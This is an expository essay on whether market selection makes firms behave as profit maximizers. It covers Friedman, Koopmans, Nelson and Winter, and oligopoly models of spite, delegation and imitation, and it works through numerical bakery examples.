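Friedman's own standards partly answer this objection. When several theories fit the facts, Friedman would prefer one that requires less initial knowledge (he called this simplicity) or one that predicts more, and more precisely (fruitfulness). The random-choice model requires less knowledge about managers. The maximizing model predicts a definite 2 units of gas a batch in the example, while the random-choice prediction depends on which methods one counts as equally likely. So there is a case for keeping the maximizing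 model when economists need exact quantities and can check them, but Shalizi's objection stands when they need only the direction of a change.

Shalizi also infers that the predictions depend on institutions, above all on the rule that producers cannot go on making losses. Friedman's exception is a case where that rule does not hold. For example, if a city covered the losses of every baker using D or E, all five methods would survive and the average batch would still take 5 units of gas after the price rose.

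### Koopmans's objection

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans criticized the argument from selection, which defends the claim that firms maximize profit by pointing to the penalty for firms that don't. If selection was economists' reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that it implies in some circumstances.

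He was asking economists to model how firms differ and the process that removes some of them, and then to check whether the survivors behave like maximizers. Such a model can give different forecasts from one that simply assumes firms maximize profit, partly because selection takes time. A baker who uses method D and makes 100 batches a year loses 150 a year after gas goes up. If she has 450 in the bank, she can last three years, and during those years the industry burns more gas than a model of maximizers predicts.

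Past competition can also leave a trade less able to adjust, because it eliminates methods that would later be useful. Suppose strong competition had pushed the price of bread down to 9 before gas became more expensive, so that only method C survived. When the price of gas rises to 1.5, the price of bread rises to 11.5, and each batch still takes 5 units of gas until somebody tries method B. In a model that assumes maximization, the whole trade switches to B at once.

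Friedman had come close to conceding the principle four years earlier. He preferred the hypothesis that leaves grow where there is light to the hypothesis that they seek light, because the first belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. Koopmans was in effect asking for the same improvement in the theory of the firm.

### What Friedman's defenders can answer

Friedman's essay is too inconsistent to give his defenders a single reply. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki argues that many of its elements, including its use of "as if", are ambiguous and inconsistent, so readers can draw several different positions from it. Mäki also edited a 2009 book that came out of a 2003 conference in Rotterdam marking the essay's fiftieth anniversary. One chapter, Jack Vromen's *Friedman's selection argument revisited*, is about the selection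 passage.

A defender could take "as if" to mean only that the predictions come out right. Koopmans's demand then has little force, since the theory makes no claim about why firms behave as they do. But selection is then no longer part of the defence, because only the record of predictions can support the theory. Alternatively, a defender could say that selection really does push firms towards the maximum. Selection is then part of the defence, and Koopmans can reasonably ask how it works and when it fails. Blume and Easley later modelled the process and found his worry justified.

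Friedman called the hypothesis's record of predictions an "even more important" body of evidence than selection, pointing to countless applications in which nothing had contradicted it. He admitted that this evidence was scattered and extremely hard to document, and he relied partly on economists' long use of the hypothesis and their failure to widely accept any coherent alternative. That is weak support, because people may keep a theory when nobody has built a better one, and his own footnote shows that most of the disputants had ignored Lester's contrary evidence.

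A better reply is that the fuller model may not be worth the trouble. Physicists have a more general theory of falling bodies, but they still use the simple formula for a ball dropped from a roof because the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra work. An economist forecasting the effect of a permanent tax may likewise not care which firms close in the meantime. This seems right, but the economist still needs to know whether the simple model is accurate enough for the industry in question, as the simple formula is for a ball but not for a feather.

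Friedman thought judgement could often settle whether a model suited a problem. He would treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors to predict how a lasting tax would affect the retail price, but not to predict how they would respond to the price controls of the Second World War. Perfect competitors would have cut production under those controls, because costs must have risen while the legal price stayed the same, yet cigarette output rose substantially. He attributed this mainly to each firm's wish to protect its market share and brand. He said economists would doubtless have foreseen the difficulty, but he gave no rule for doing so.

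Friedman did once state a condition that others could check. He suggested that racial or religious discrimination in hiring is closely related to the degree of monopoly in an industry. In a competitive industry, he proposed, discrimination would be significant only where an employee's race or religion affected customers or the willingness of colleagues to work with them, and it would not depend on the employer's own prejudices. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice gives up profit, and on this hypothesis he can do so only where competition is weak. Friedman offered no data. He expected economists to find the idea more plausible than sociologists would, and wrote that the decisive test was whether it worked.

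## Winter and Nelson on what selection needs in order to work, 1964 to 1982

Koopmans wanted economists to model the selection of firms instead of assuming its outcome. Sidney Winter took up the task in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), work he had begun in 1959 as a graduate student at Yale. He thought that studies of actual firms already counted against the idea that managers maximize profit. Friedman argued that this did not matter, because competition would produce the maximizing result anyway. To test this argument, Winter gave the firms in a model industry simple rules of behaviour and asked whether the industry's evolution would force them to act as maximizers.

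Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to depend on several key issues that Friedman never mentioned. In 2002, Winter and his collaborator Richard Nelson gave a short list of conditions an industry must meet before selection can do what Friedman expected. *Selection in asset markets* summarizes them as variety (firms must differ), behavioural continuity (firms must keep their methods), profit-induced growth (profitable firms must grow) and limited path dependence (early accidents must not determine who wins). Newcomers also must not keep bringing back the methods that selection removes, and market conditions must hold long enough for selection to have an effect.

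### Methods have to last

Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. But selection depends on behaviour that persists, as habits do and chance choices do not. Suppose a hundred bakers each toss a coin every January to choose between a method that returns 10 per cent and one that returns 5. After twenty years, some own much bigger businesses than others because they were luckier. The next January, about half of the trade's capital will still go into the worse method, as in the first year, because a baker's past luck does not predict the next toss.

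Becker's bakers also chose at random, but they avoided this problem because only those who lost money drew again. If all of them had drawn a new method every year, two-fifths would have lost money in any year after the price of gas rose. As long as the loss-makers could stay in business, the average batch would have gone on using 5 units of gas.

For selection to work, a firm must keep a method long enough for the growth it brings to matter. Imitation, Alchian's counterpart to heredity, may explain how a method spreads from one firm to another, but not why a firm uses the same method from year to year. Nelson and Winter offered an explanation for this persistence in 1982.

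### Profit has to turn into growth

According to Friedman, a firm that behaves like a maximizer acquires resources with which to expand. Whether it does expand is up to its owner. If a firm raises no money from outside, its capital grows each year at the rate

g = b × r

where r is the return on its capital and b is the share of profit that the owner puts back.

Suppose one bakery earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, another earns 8, and both reinvest all their profit. Each year the ratio of the weaker bakery's size to the stronger one's is multiplied by 1.08/1.10, or about 0.982, so it halves about every 38 years. If the owner of the stronger bakery takes out 30 per cent of the profit, her bakery grows at 7 per cent and loses ground. She can take out at most 20 per cent without falling behind. The table gives the weaker bakery's share of their combined capital when the two start out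 equal.

| Years | Stronger bakery reinvests everything | Stronger bakery pays out 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 52% |
| 38 | 33% | 59% |
| 100 | 14% | 72% |
| 250 | 1% | 91% |

In the right-hand column, an observer who took size as a sign of good management would pick the wrong bakery. The owner of the more profitable bakery has not necessarily made a mistake, since she may have enjoyed spending the money or invested it well elsewhere. But the method that earns more is losing market share.

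Even in the left-hand column, selection is slow. It is faster when the gap in returns is wide. With returns of 15 and 5 per cent, the weaker bakery's relative size halves in under eight years. Selection through retained earnings can therefore shrink very wasteful firms to a small share of the trade within a few decades, while mildly wasteful ones keep a large share for generations. These figures assume that prices stay the same. If the stronger bakery's expansion pushes down the price of bread, the weaker one's return falls too, and its owner may close long before slower growth alone would have made the bakery insignificant.

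Some good firms cannot expand their success, however much their owners reinvest. A restaurant may owe its profit to one cook, who can't run two kitchens. If the owner opens a second restaurant and it earns only what a mediocre rival earns, the town still has one excellent restaurant among many ordinary ones.

### Good methods have to exist, and bad ones must not keep coming back

Selection can favour only the best method in use. Comparing the surviving firms won't show that a better method is missing, because each does as well as its rivals.

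A good method may also stay too rare to matter for a long time. If bakeries with 1 per cent of a trade's capital earn 10 per cent a year on it, the rest earn 8 per cent and all of them reinvest their profits, the better method will take about 250 years to account for half of the capital. An economist who knows only that some firms maximize therefore can't tell whether the industry as a whole is close to maximizing.

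New firms can also keep selection from eliminating badly run ones. Suppose a town always has 100 bakeries. Each year a fifth of the badly run ones close, and so does a twentieth of the well-run ones, when their owners retire. Newcomers replace them, and half of the newcomers run their bakeries badly. The numbers settle at 20 badly run bakeries and 80 well-run ones, because at that point 4 of each sort close and 4 of each sort open every year. Badly run bakeries persist even though they are four times as likely to close as well-run ones. If only one newcomer in ten ran a bakery badly, the number of badly run bakeries would settle at about 3.

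Newcomers usually start small, so they affect the trade's output less than its number of firms. But if enough hopeful people arrive each year, sell bread below cost until their savings run out, and are replaced by others, the price may never rise to what a well-run bakery needs. Enke's version of the argument relied on newcomers to push the price down until only maximizers could survive. That works if the newcomers know roughly what they are doing, or at least stop arriving when the trade is no longer profitable.

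### Conditions have to hold long enough

The slow pace of selection calculated above matters most when conditions change. Suppose gas is cheap for twenty years and then expensive for twenty. One bakery's method earns 10 per cent when gas is cheap and 8 per cent when it is expensive, and another's does the reverse. If both reinvest everything, they are level after forty years, and selection has favoured each for half of that time. An economist who studied the trade in the twentieth year would find the first method ahead and might conclude that it was better.

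*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, calls this the problem of partial adjustment. Firms take time to open, change and close, so the firms a researcher observes may not be those that would remain if the process had finished. It describes a 1994 study in which Carroll and Harrison simulated competition among organizations, using models set to match the results of a large body of earlier research on real ones. The models took a very long time to settle. In many runs, a weaker strategy that gained enough of a foothold early was never displaced by a stronger one. This is the path dependence that Nelson and Winter said must be limited.

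A longer record does not always make it easier to select the most skilled firms. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, which the same introduction summarizes, a firm's performance depends partly on skill and partly on luck. The luck carries over from one year to the next, as it would for a baker whose shop happens to stand beside a new railway station, and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from lucky firms, so selection on performance can end up working against the most skilled ones. If luck were independent from year to year and rarely extreme, a longer record would be a better guide to skill.

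### Satisficing and the innovating remnant

So far the bakers have kept their methods whatever happened, but real firms often change theirs when things go badly. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficing firm keeps its methods as long as the results are good enough, and looks for others only when they are not.

This behaviour seems likely to leave an industry short of the maximum. In the earlier example, every baker made four batches by custom and sold them at 10.5. Each owner had the 6 she needed, so none would look for anything better. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) argued that an industry of satisficing firms can still reach the textbook outcome if a few firms, the innovating remnant, keep trying new things when they have no need to.

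The bakery trade shows how a remnant could work. One restless baker tries making three batches and has 7.5 left instead of 6. Newcomers copy her, and their bread brings the price down to 10. At that price a four-batch bakery has only 4 left, so the other bakers become dissatisfied and start searching. Suppose each of them picks a number of batches from one to four at random every year, and keeps it if it leaves at least 6. At a price of 10, only two or three batches leave that much, so half of the searchers succeed in any year. If the price stays there, about 3 per cent are still searching after five years. The trade has reached the profit-maximizing output, perhaps without any bakery having to close.

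The example assumes that a good enough method is easy to find. If only one method in a hundred were good enough, a baker who tried one a year would have an even chance of still looking after 69 years, and she would have run out of money long before that. The example also assumes that bakers can bear a shortfall of 2 a year for a while, and that the price falls far enough to make the others dissatisfied. If a few bakers found a better method but kept it secret and stayed small, very little would change.

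The argument depends as much on what owners consider good enough as on the remnant. It works because every baker wants at least the 6 she could earn elsewhere. An owner content with 4 doesn't start searching when the price falls to 10, and if 4 pays her bills, she can keep making four batches.

### What firms inherit, according to Nelson and Winter

Winter was at first concerned with industries, and gave the firms in his models whatever rules made the analysis convenient. Meanwhile, researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, led by Richard Cyert, James March and Simon, were studying how firms actually make decisions. They found that large businesses set prices, output and inputs through standard procedures and local bargaining, within strategies chosen by senior managers, rather than by working out the best option in each case. Reviewing Cyert and March's 1963 book for the *American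 Economic Review*, Winter concluded that the Carnegie group described firms well but had not asked how such firms would affect a whole market. He had been working on that question with much less realistic firms.

Winter and Nelson brought the two lines of work together. They had been colleagues at RAND, where Alchian had written his study of learning curves, and they talked there in the late 1960s about firms, technology and growth. Their book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter 1982), came out thirteen years after they first tried to turn those conversations into an article. In it, firms have certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time and search for new ones, while the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others.

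Winter and Nelson answer the question Alchian left open with the routine, a firm's regular and persistent way of doing things. A routine works roughly like a gene, because it makes next year's firm resemble this year's. Winter distinguishes a routine from the procedure in the company manual, because what people repeatedly do may be quite different from what it prescribes.

Routines last partly because they rest on skills. Winter points to a 1994 experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan in which pairs of people played a cooperative game. The players became faster with practice, but their speed depended on the form in which they met a problem as well as on its logic. This suggests they were relying on habit, because the form of a problem should not affect people who reason it out afresh. Because the experiment studied pairs in a laboratory rather than a firm such as a steel company, it supports only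 the first step of the argument, from the habits of one person to the shared habits of a small group.

Routines also last because they settle disputes. Nelson and Winter describe a routine as a truce among people with conflicting interests. If a bakery's staff have agreed on who works at four in the morning, the owner may keep a wasteful rota because changing it would reopen the quarrel.

Winter thinks the wish for profit is probably strongest at the top of a large company, well away from the staff who set individual prices and order supplies. Top managers have other things to attend to, and they may be wise to let daily operations run by themselves most of the time. On this view, the full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch found could be a sensible routine in a firm that cares a great deal about profit. It would still differ from the textbook rule, and prices would respond differently, or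 more slowly, when demand changed.

When results disappoint, the firm starts to search for a solution. It usually begins near the trouble and widens the search if that fails, and in a large company managers pass the problem up the hierarchy until somebody deals with it. Firms consider only some of the possible solutions, and their experience, their equipment and their managers' view of the situation all influence which ones, so two firms with the same problem may find different solutions, and neither may find the best one.

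Selection works alongside search, through investment, as firms with profitable routines expand and those with unprofitable ones contract. Nelson and Winter modeled selection and search together in computer simulations built on Markov processes, in which an industry's next state depends on its present state and on chance. They used the simulations to study how firms respond to changing input prices, how technology drives growth, and how firms compete by innovating. They were mostly interested in how an industry changes on the way to equilibrium, while standard theory concentrates on the equilibrium itself.

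### The model in which maximizers win

Nelson and Winter constructed a model in which the firms that survive selection in the long run behave as if they maximized profit. As Blume and Easley describe it, the model covers one industry with fixed prices, where all firms have access to the same technology and finance their growth from retained earnings.

The reason is simple once prices are fixed. Each way of running a firm then has a fixed return on capital. If K₁ and K₂ are the capital of two firms, r₁ and r₂ their returns, and both reinvest all their profit, then each year

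K₁/K₂ is multiplied by (1 + r₁)/(1 + r₂)

If r₁ is the larger return, the ratio grows without limit. The firm with the highest return in the industry therefore gains on every other firm, and its share of the capital approaches 100 per cent. When all firms can use the same technology, a firm that makes the most profitable choices earns the highest possible return, so if such a firm is present, it ends up with nearly all the capital.

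The condition about technology is easy to overlook, but without it selection can favour a firm that does not maximize profit. Suppose one baker has a secret family recipe that would return 15 per cent with good management, but she prices her bread badly and earns 12. Her rivals make no mistakes and earn 10 with ordinary recipes. She will take over the trade while still pricing badly, and an economist who modelled her as a profit maximizer would predict the wrong price. The same thing could happen if all the recipes were equally good at the start but one firm's later discoveries stayed private.

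Nelson and Winter also worried about the assumption of fixed prices. They warned that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions, and the five methods in Becker's bakery example do change places in this way. With labour at 1 a unit and gas at a price of p, the cost of a batch by methods B and C is

B: 8 + 2p
C: 4 + 5p

Method C is cheaper than B when gas costs less than about 1.33, and B is cheaper above that. Suppose the town's bakeries burn much of its gas. While gas is cheap, the bakers who use C earn more and expand, which raises demand for gas and pushes its price up toward the level at which C loses its advantage.

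In this case the trade may settle with gas at 1.33, where B and C cost the same and either maximizes profit. But the process may not always settle. Nelson and Winter raised this problem without working out what happens when selection among firms changes prices throughout an economy and those prices in turn affect selection. Blume and Easley later proved that this interaction can make selection fail.

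Stable prices create a further difficulty. While gas costs 1, a baker who always uses method C out of habit behaves the same as one who compares all the methods every week. Selection therefore can't favour the second baker, although only she would respond at once to a change in price.

### What it means to maximize

Hodgson returned to the dispute in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), thirty years after Winter's paper, which he thought was much less well known than Friedman's essay. He used newer work on evolution to critically examine the circumstances in which Winter thought selection could favour maximizers. He also argued that it is neither obvious nor straightforward what it means for a firm to maximize when firms are evolving, a matter both sides had largely taken for granted.

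Suppose a careless baker saves money by not maintaining her ovens, and earns 12 this year and 8 in every later year, while a careful baker earns 10 every year. The careless baker has the larger profit over one year, but they are equal over two, and the careful baker is ahead by 30 to 28 over three. If a price war in the first year closes every bakery that would otherwise have earned less than 11, only the careless baker survives. If it comes in the third year and closes those that would have earned less than 9, only the careful baker does. Who survives therefore depends on when the price war comes, and the survivor may not be the baker with the larger profit over the number of years one chooses to count.

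Working out the best method also costs money. If a baker spends 3 a year on it and gains only 2 from using the result, a neighbour who copies last year's most successful baker may earn more. One could call the neighbour the true maximizer, since she has allowed for the cost of deciding. But then a firm that follows a crude habit may count as a maximizer too, and it is hard to say which firms the theory rules out. Economists can avoid this ambiguity by defining maximization in advance, for example as achieving the highest value of all future profits at a stated interest rate. They then have to show that selection favours firms that maximize in that sense, and not merely those with the most cash in a bad year.

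In his 2016 essay, Winter says that the deep problem with profit maximization lies in the set of options that economists assume a firm has. Textbooks assume that a firm picks the best option from a complete list, but a real firm first has to discover or invent its options, and it can look at only a few of them. Which options it finds depends on its history, and on universities, government programmes and other firms. If nobody knows the full list, no one can check whether a surviving firm has chosen the best option.

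He held that a good theory would make clear "when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption and when not", but he did not call for economists to abandon the assumption. He accepted Friedman's comparison with the formula for a falling body as a defence of a useful approximation, but denied that a useful approximation is the same as a good theory. He also credited standard economics with recognizing the force of economic self-interest and tracing its sometimes surprising consequences.

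Winter also criticized his own side. Some evolutionary models describe firms that solve problems and learn, others describe markets of firms with fixed or nearly fixed routines, and he thought the two groups were only weakly connected. This leaves a gap in the case against Friedman, since firms that learn well might come much closer to maximizing than the firms in most models of selection.

### Imitation without exit

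Defenders of the market-selection hypothesis can use that gap to reply that poor methods may disappear even if few firms close, because firms copy what works. Alchian made this point in 1950, and imitation is one way for Nelson and Winter's firms to search. The reply is strong because copying can spread a method much faster than growth can. If one bakery earns 8 per cent and its rival earns 10, growth alone takes 38 years to halve the first bakery's size relative to the second. If one in twenty of the bakeries still using the worse method switched to the better one each year, half would have switched in about fourteen years, without any having to shrink. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, industries also become less concentrated when firms imitate than when they innovate, which makes sense if laggards that copy the leaders can keep up with them.

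For imitation to work, a firm has to know which of its rivals is doing well and why. In the model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, the most successful firms are often the luckiest, so a baker who copied the leader might adopt methods that suit a shop beside a railway station when his own shop is nowhere near one. The leader's method may also have many parts that work only together. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports Levinthal's finding that firms become much worse at finding improvements as their parts become more interconnected. It also reports Pontikes and Barnett's finding that organizations quick to move into an area of knowledge once its value was clear gained less from it in the market than those with a long commitment to it.

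Copying also can't produce anything better than the best method in use, so an industry of imitators still needs some firms that innovate. If copying is too quick and easy, firms have less reason to innovate, because a baker who pays for an experiment will share the gain with everyone who copies her.

Imitation also requires an owner who wants more profit or at least fears a loss, so owners' motives matter again, as Penrose had said. A baker who earns 8 per cent, needs only 6 and likes her work as it is has no reason to copy a neighbour who earns 10. Unless the neighbour's expansion lowers the price of bread, she only loses market share gradually as the neighbour grows faster, and she may retire long before that makes much difference.

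## Why profit maximizers can lose when rivals are few

In the Nelson and Winter model where profit maximizers end up with nearly all the capital, prices are fixed, so no firm can change what another earns. In a town with only two bakeries, each baker's output changes the price that both receive. From the 1980s on, economists showed that in such markets a firm that does not maximize profit can earn more than its rivals, and sometimes more than it would have earned by maximizing.

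### Losing less than a rival

Suppose two bakers, A and B, sell the same bread and, for simplicity, have no costs. The price of a batch is 12 minus the total number of batches they bake. If B makes 4 batches, A earns 16 by making 4 and only 15 by making 3 or 5. B faces the same choice, so when both maximize profit, each makes 4 batches and earns 16. Economists call this outcome a Cournot equilibrium.

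If A makes 6 while B stays at 4, the price falls to 2, so A earns 12 and B earns 8. A earns 4 less than before, but B earns 8 less, so A is now ahead. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behaviour spiteful and used it against Friedman's claim that profit maximization summarizes the conditions for survival. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

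If each baker must earn 10 a year to stay in business, both can stay when they make 4 batches each. If A makes 6 instead, she still earns enough but B does not. After B closes, A can keep making 6, the most profitable output for a baker with no rival, and earn 36. One could say A was maximizing profit all along, over a longer period, which is the ambiguity Hodgson noticed. But the outcome is the same if A bakes 6 out of habit or because she dislikes B.

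The argument holds only if A and B compete with each other for survival. Suppose instead that a bank lends only to the most profitable bakeries across ten towns, and that both bakers maximize profit in each of the nine towns other than A's. A earns 12, less than the 16 earned by each of the eighteen bakeries in those towns, so she misses out on a loan because of her spite.

A firm that earns more profit does not always grow at a faster rate. Both bakers sell at the same price, so A earns more only because she sells more. If 6 batches need 50% more capital than 4, the two bakers earn the same return on their capital, and reinvesting it gives A no advantage. Spite helps when firms need similar sums to survive whatever their size, for example because each must pay a similar rent or support one owner.

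### Why spite matters less as firms become many

As long as the price is above cost, a baker can earn more than the others by making more than they do. This advantage ends at the competitive outcome, where total output is 12 and the price is zero. A maximizer stops expanding before that point, because each extra batch lowers the price of all her other batches. With n bakeries, each makes 12/(n + 1) if all of them maximize and 12/n at the competitive outcome.

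| Bakeries | Batches each, if all maximize | Batches each, at the competitive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.120 |

With two bakeries, the competitive output is 50 per cent above the profit-maximizing output, and with a hundred it is 1 per cent above. A maximizer and the firm most likely to survive therefore behave almost identically when there are many firms. Spite also gains a baker less, because her lead over her rivals is her extra output times the gap between price and cost, which is already small. Schaffer's objection hardly affects Enke's argument, since Enke assumed intense competition, but it does weaken Friedman's.

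### Making a rival back down

So far B has made 4 batches whatever A does. Suppose instead that A commits to making 6, and B knows it. B's most profitable response is to make 3, which brings the price to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. A again earns more than B, but this time she also earns more than the 16 she would have made as a maximizer.

A is still not maximizing by the ordinary test, because with B making 3 batches, A could make 4.5, sell them at 4.5 each and earn 20.25. But B makes only 3 because B is sure that A will not do this. If B thought A would always choose the most profitable response, both would go back to making 4 batches.

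John Vickers made the general point in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) that someone may get results she likes better by handing her decisions to an agent with different preferences. He quoted the American economist Thomas Schelling, who had observed that extortionists employ thugs because a thug will carry out a threat that his employer might shrink from. Vickers's business example was a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. Once the newcomer has arrived, making room for it is more profitable than fighting it, so a profit-maximizing manager would do that. If the manager is known to enjoy fighting, the newcomer may stay away and no fight takes place.

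Something similar can happen with the bakeries. Suppose A is the only baker in town and B will open only if she expects to earn at least 10 a year. If B expects A to cut back to 4, she expects to earn 16, so she opens. If she knows that A will make 6 regardless, she can earn at most 9, so she stays out and A earns 36.

### Managers rewarded for sales

An owner can make this kind of commitment through a manager's pay. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first chooses how much the manager's pay will depend on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and the state of demand, and decide how much to produce.

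Suppose a batch in the bakery example costs 6 to make and sells for 18 minus total output, so the profit per batch is still 12 minus total output. If A's owner pays her manager on profit and revenue with equal weight, the manager acts as if a batch cost only 3, because half of the reward ignores cost. Against a rival who maximizes profit, the manager makes 6 batches, the rival cuts back to 3, and A's owner earns 18, which is more than she would earn if she told her manager to maximize profit.

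Scrimitore notes in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* that Vickers showed one firm's delegation is equivalent to letting that firm set its output first, but that this holds only when no other firm delegates. In the bakery example, B's owner can reward sales too. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, each owner puts 60 per cent of the weight on profit and 40 per cent on sales, and each bakery makes 4.8 batches.

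| Owners who reward sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 |
| Only A | 18 | 9 |
| Both | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Both owners would be better off if neither rewarded sales, but neither gains by stopping alone. If B's owner went back to rewarding only profit, her profit would drop from 11.52 to 10.24. Customers benefit because the price is 8.4 instead of 10.

The advantage depends on B seeing A's commitment and believing it. If B has not heard about the contract, she makes her usual 4 batches, and A's owner earns 12 instead of 18. Even if B has seen the contract, she has reason to doubt it, because once she has cut back to 3, A's owner would like the manager to cut back too. Fershtman and Judd reply that firms seldom change these contracts, that managers would learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly, and that every owner wants the contract known. This is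 plausible for a published bonus scheme, but it does less to rule out an owner privately telling the manager to cut back.

B must also be free to respond. If B's owner had ordered 4 batches in advance, A's commitment would only cost A's owner money. Fershtman and Judd admit that if owners could foresee demand exactly, both might fix output in advance and earn the ordinary profit of 16. They assume uncertain demand partly because an owner who cannot foresee demand wants a manager who can adapt to it.

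They also proved that the weight on profit approaches 100 per cent as the number of firms grows. In the bakery example, owners would put about 18 per cent of the weight on sales if there were ten bakeries and about 2 per cent if there were a hundred. A monopolist's owner would put all the weight on profit because there is no rival to influence, so the distortion arises mainly in industries with a few firms.

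### When firms compete on price

The direction of the distortion depends on whether firms compete on quantity or price. Suppose the two bakeries sell different kinds of bread and set prices instead of quantities. If A raises her price, B can raise hers a little without losing customers. Fershtman and Judd found that owners in such a market make managers less eager to sell, which raises prices and both firms' profits. Sklivas (1987) similarly found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms behave more competitively if they compete on quantity and more like a cartel if they compete on price.

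Suppose each bakery sells 12 batches, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price, again with no costs. If both maximize, each charges 8 and earns 64. If A commits to 8.8, B's best price is 8.2, and A earns 64.24 while B earns 67.24. Both gain, but B gains more, so A is the one at risk if the less profitable bakery must close. When firms compete on price, then, committing to a higher price can raise an owner's profit, while earning more than her rival can require committing to a lower one.

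There is little evidence that owners use pay in this way. Chopin tested the predictions on executives' pay in *Executive compensation in oligopolies* and did not confirm them. The effects of profit and sales on pay varied widely between firms and industries, though most firms rewarded managers for increases in profit. But an owner can get the same effect without a contract if rivals know that she likes to bake a lot of bread.

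### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that these results do not depend on carefully chosen examples. They proved that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every kind of bias in a player's aims, some degree of the bias raises the player's actual payoff.

Their reasoning rests on the difference between two effects. If A changes her output slightly and B responds, the change in A's profit is roughly

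Δπ_A ≈ (∂π_A/∂q_A) Δq_A + (∂π_A/∂q_B) Δq_B

where π_A is A's profit and q_A and q_B are the two outputs. The first term is the direct effect of A's own change, and the second is the indirect effect through B. At a profit maximum the first term is zero, because small steps in either direction make almost no difference. The second term is usually not zero.

Suppose A commits to 4.2 batches instead of 4. If B did not react, A would earn 15.96, which is 0.04 less than before. But B cuts back to 3.9, which adds 0.42 to A's profit and brings it to 16.38. Halving A's increase in output cuts the direct loss to a quarter but the gain from B's response only to about half, so the gain outweighs the loss when the increase is small enough.

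Heifetz and colleagues then model a population of people with different biases who meet at random. The more successful types spread at the expense of the others. The population never becomes all maximizers, because if it came close, someone with a small bias of the right kind would earn more than the maximizers and multiply.

Whether a non-financial goal helps or hurts a firm depends on how it changes what rivals do. If a baker is known to prefer short days and makes 3 batches whatever happens, B responds by making 4.5. The first baker then earns 13.5 and B earns 20.25. In the same town, a baker known to love full shelves does better than a maximizer. The theorem therefore doesn't promise that any particular goal will survive.

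In a worked example, Heifetz and colleagues considered overconfident players, who overestimate what their own output will bring in. In the bakery case, the bias to which the population converges approaches 2.4 a batch as the two breads become perfect substitutes. Managers given the sales bonus above underestimate their costs by exactly this amount in Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium. Selection could thus fill a trade with mildly overconfident bakers who behave as if their owners had given them that bonus.

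The theorem covers choices that vary by degrees, such as output or price, but not choices between a few fixed options or firms already at a limit. Its other main assumption is that players can see each other's aims, though in the overconfidence example the bias survives when they see them imperfectly. When nobody can observe anyone's aims, as in related models that Heifetz and colleagues point to, the profit maximizer is stable, because a hidden goal cannot influence a rival and so brings only the direct loss.

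### Copying the most successful firm

Alchian thought that firms copy what seems to work, and that success is relative. With few rivals, copying can drive profits to zero. Suppose both bakers make 4 batches and A tries 6. A earns 12 and B earns 8, so B copies A. Now both make 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. If B then tries 5, the price rises to 1 and B earns 5, but A earns 6, so A doesn't copy B. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1996, published as an article in 1997) proves more generally that if firms mostly copy the most successful and occasionally experiment, they all produce the competitive output in the long run.

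This outcome partly supports the as-if claim. Two imitators charge the price that an economist would predict for many small maximizers who take the price as given. But neither maximizes her own profit, since a baker whose rival makes 6 could earn 9 by making 3. The economist's model predicts the price correctly but is wrong about the number of competitors and how much each could earn.

The proof can fail if firms' costs differ or if firms remember past profits. Suppose A pays 5 less in rent than B, which B does not know, and both make 6. If A cuts back to 5, she earns 5 from bread and saves 5 on rent, for a total of 10, while B earns 6. B concludes that 5 is the better output and copies it. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that if fixed costs differ even slightly and firms can change output in small enough steps, the industry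 will spend some of its time at every output level that all firms could share. Similarly, a baker who remembers earning 16 when both made 4 will not copy a neighbour who earns 12. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, found that if imitators remember at least one earlier period, output can settle anywhere between the Cournot and the competitive level.

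### Experiments with two and three firms

Economists have tested these predictions by paying students to run imaginary firms. Apesteguia and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by Huck and others in 1999 and by Offerman and others in 2002. Players who had only enough information to work out their best response moved towards the Cournot outcome. When players could also see their rivals' choices and profits, they competed harder and earned less, although in textbook theory the extra information should make no difference.

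In their own experiment, 45 students in London played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. The price was 120 minus total output and there were no production costs, but the players knew neither fact. In each round they picked one of 40 numbered actions, which stood for outputs from 20 to 40, and then saw what all three had chosen and earned. Joint profit was highest when each firm produced 20, while the Cournot output was 30 per firm and the competitive output was 40. Players were alike in seven groups, but in the other eight one player received a hidden bonus of 50 points every round, to test whether this advantage would disrupt imitation as the theory predicted.

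Average output was 34.1 in the equal groups and 34.7 in the unequal ones. Excluding the bonus, profits were about 40 and 42 per cent below the Cournot level, respectively. The most common choice in both treatments was 40. Computer simulations of imitators had predicted that profits would be at least 35 per cent higher with the bonus, but the experiment found no significant difference. With only fifteen groups, it could have missed a modest effect. The students also had little information except each other's results, which makes copying more likely than it would be among bakers who know their customers.

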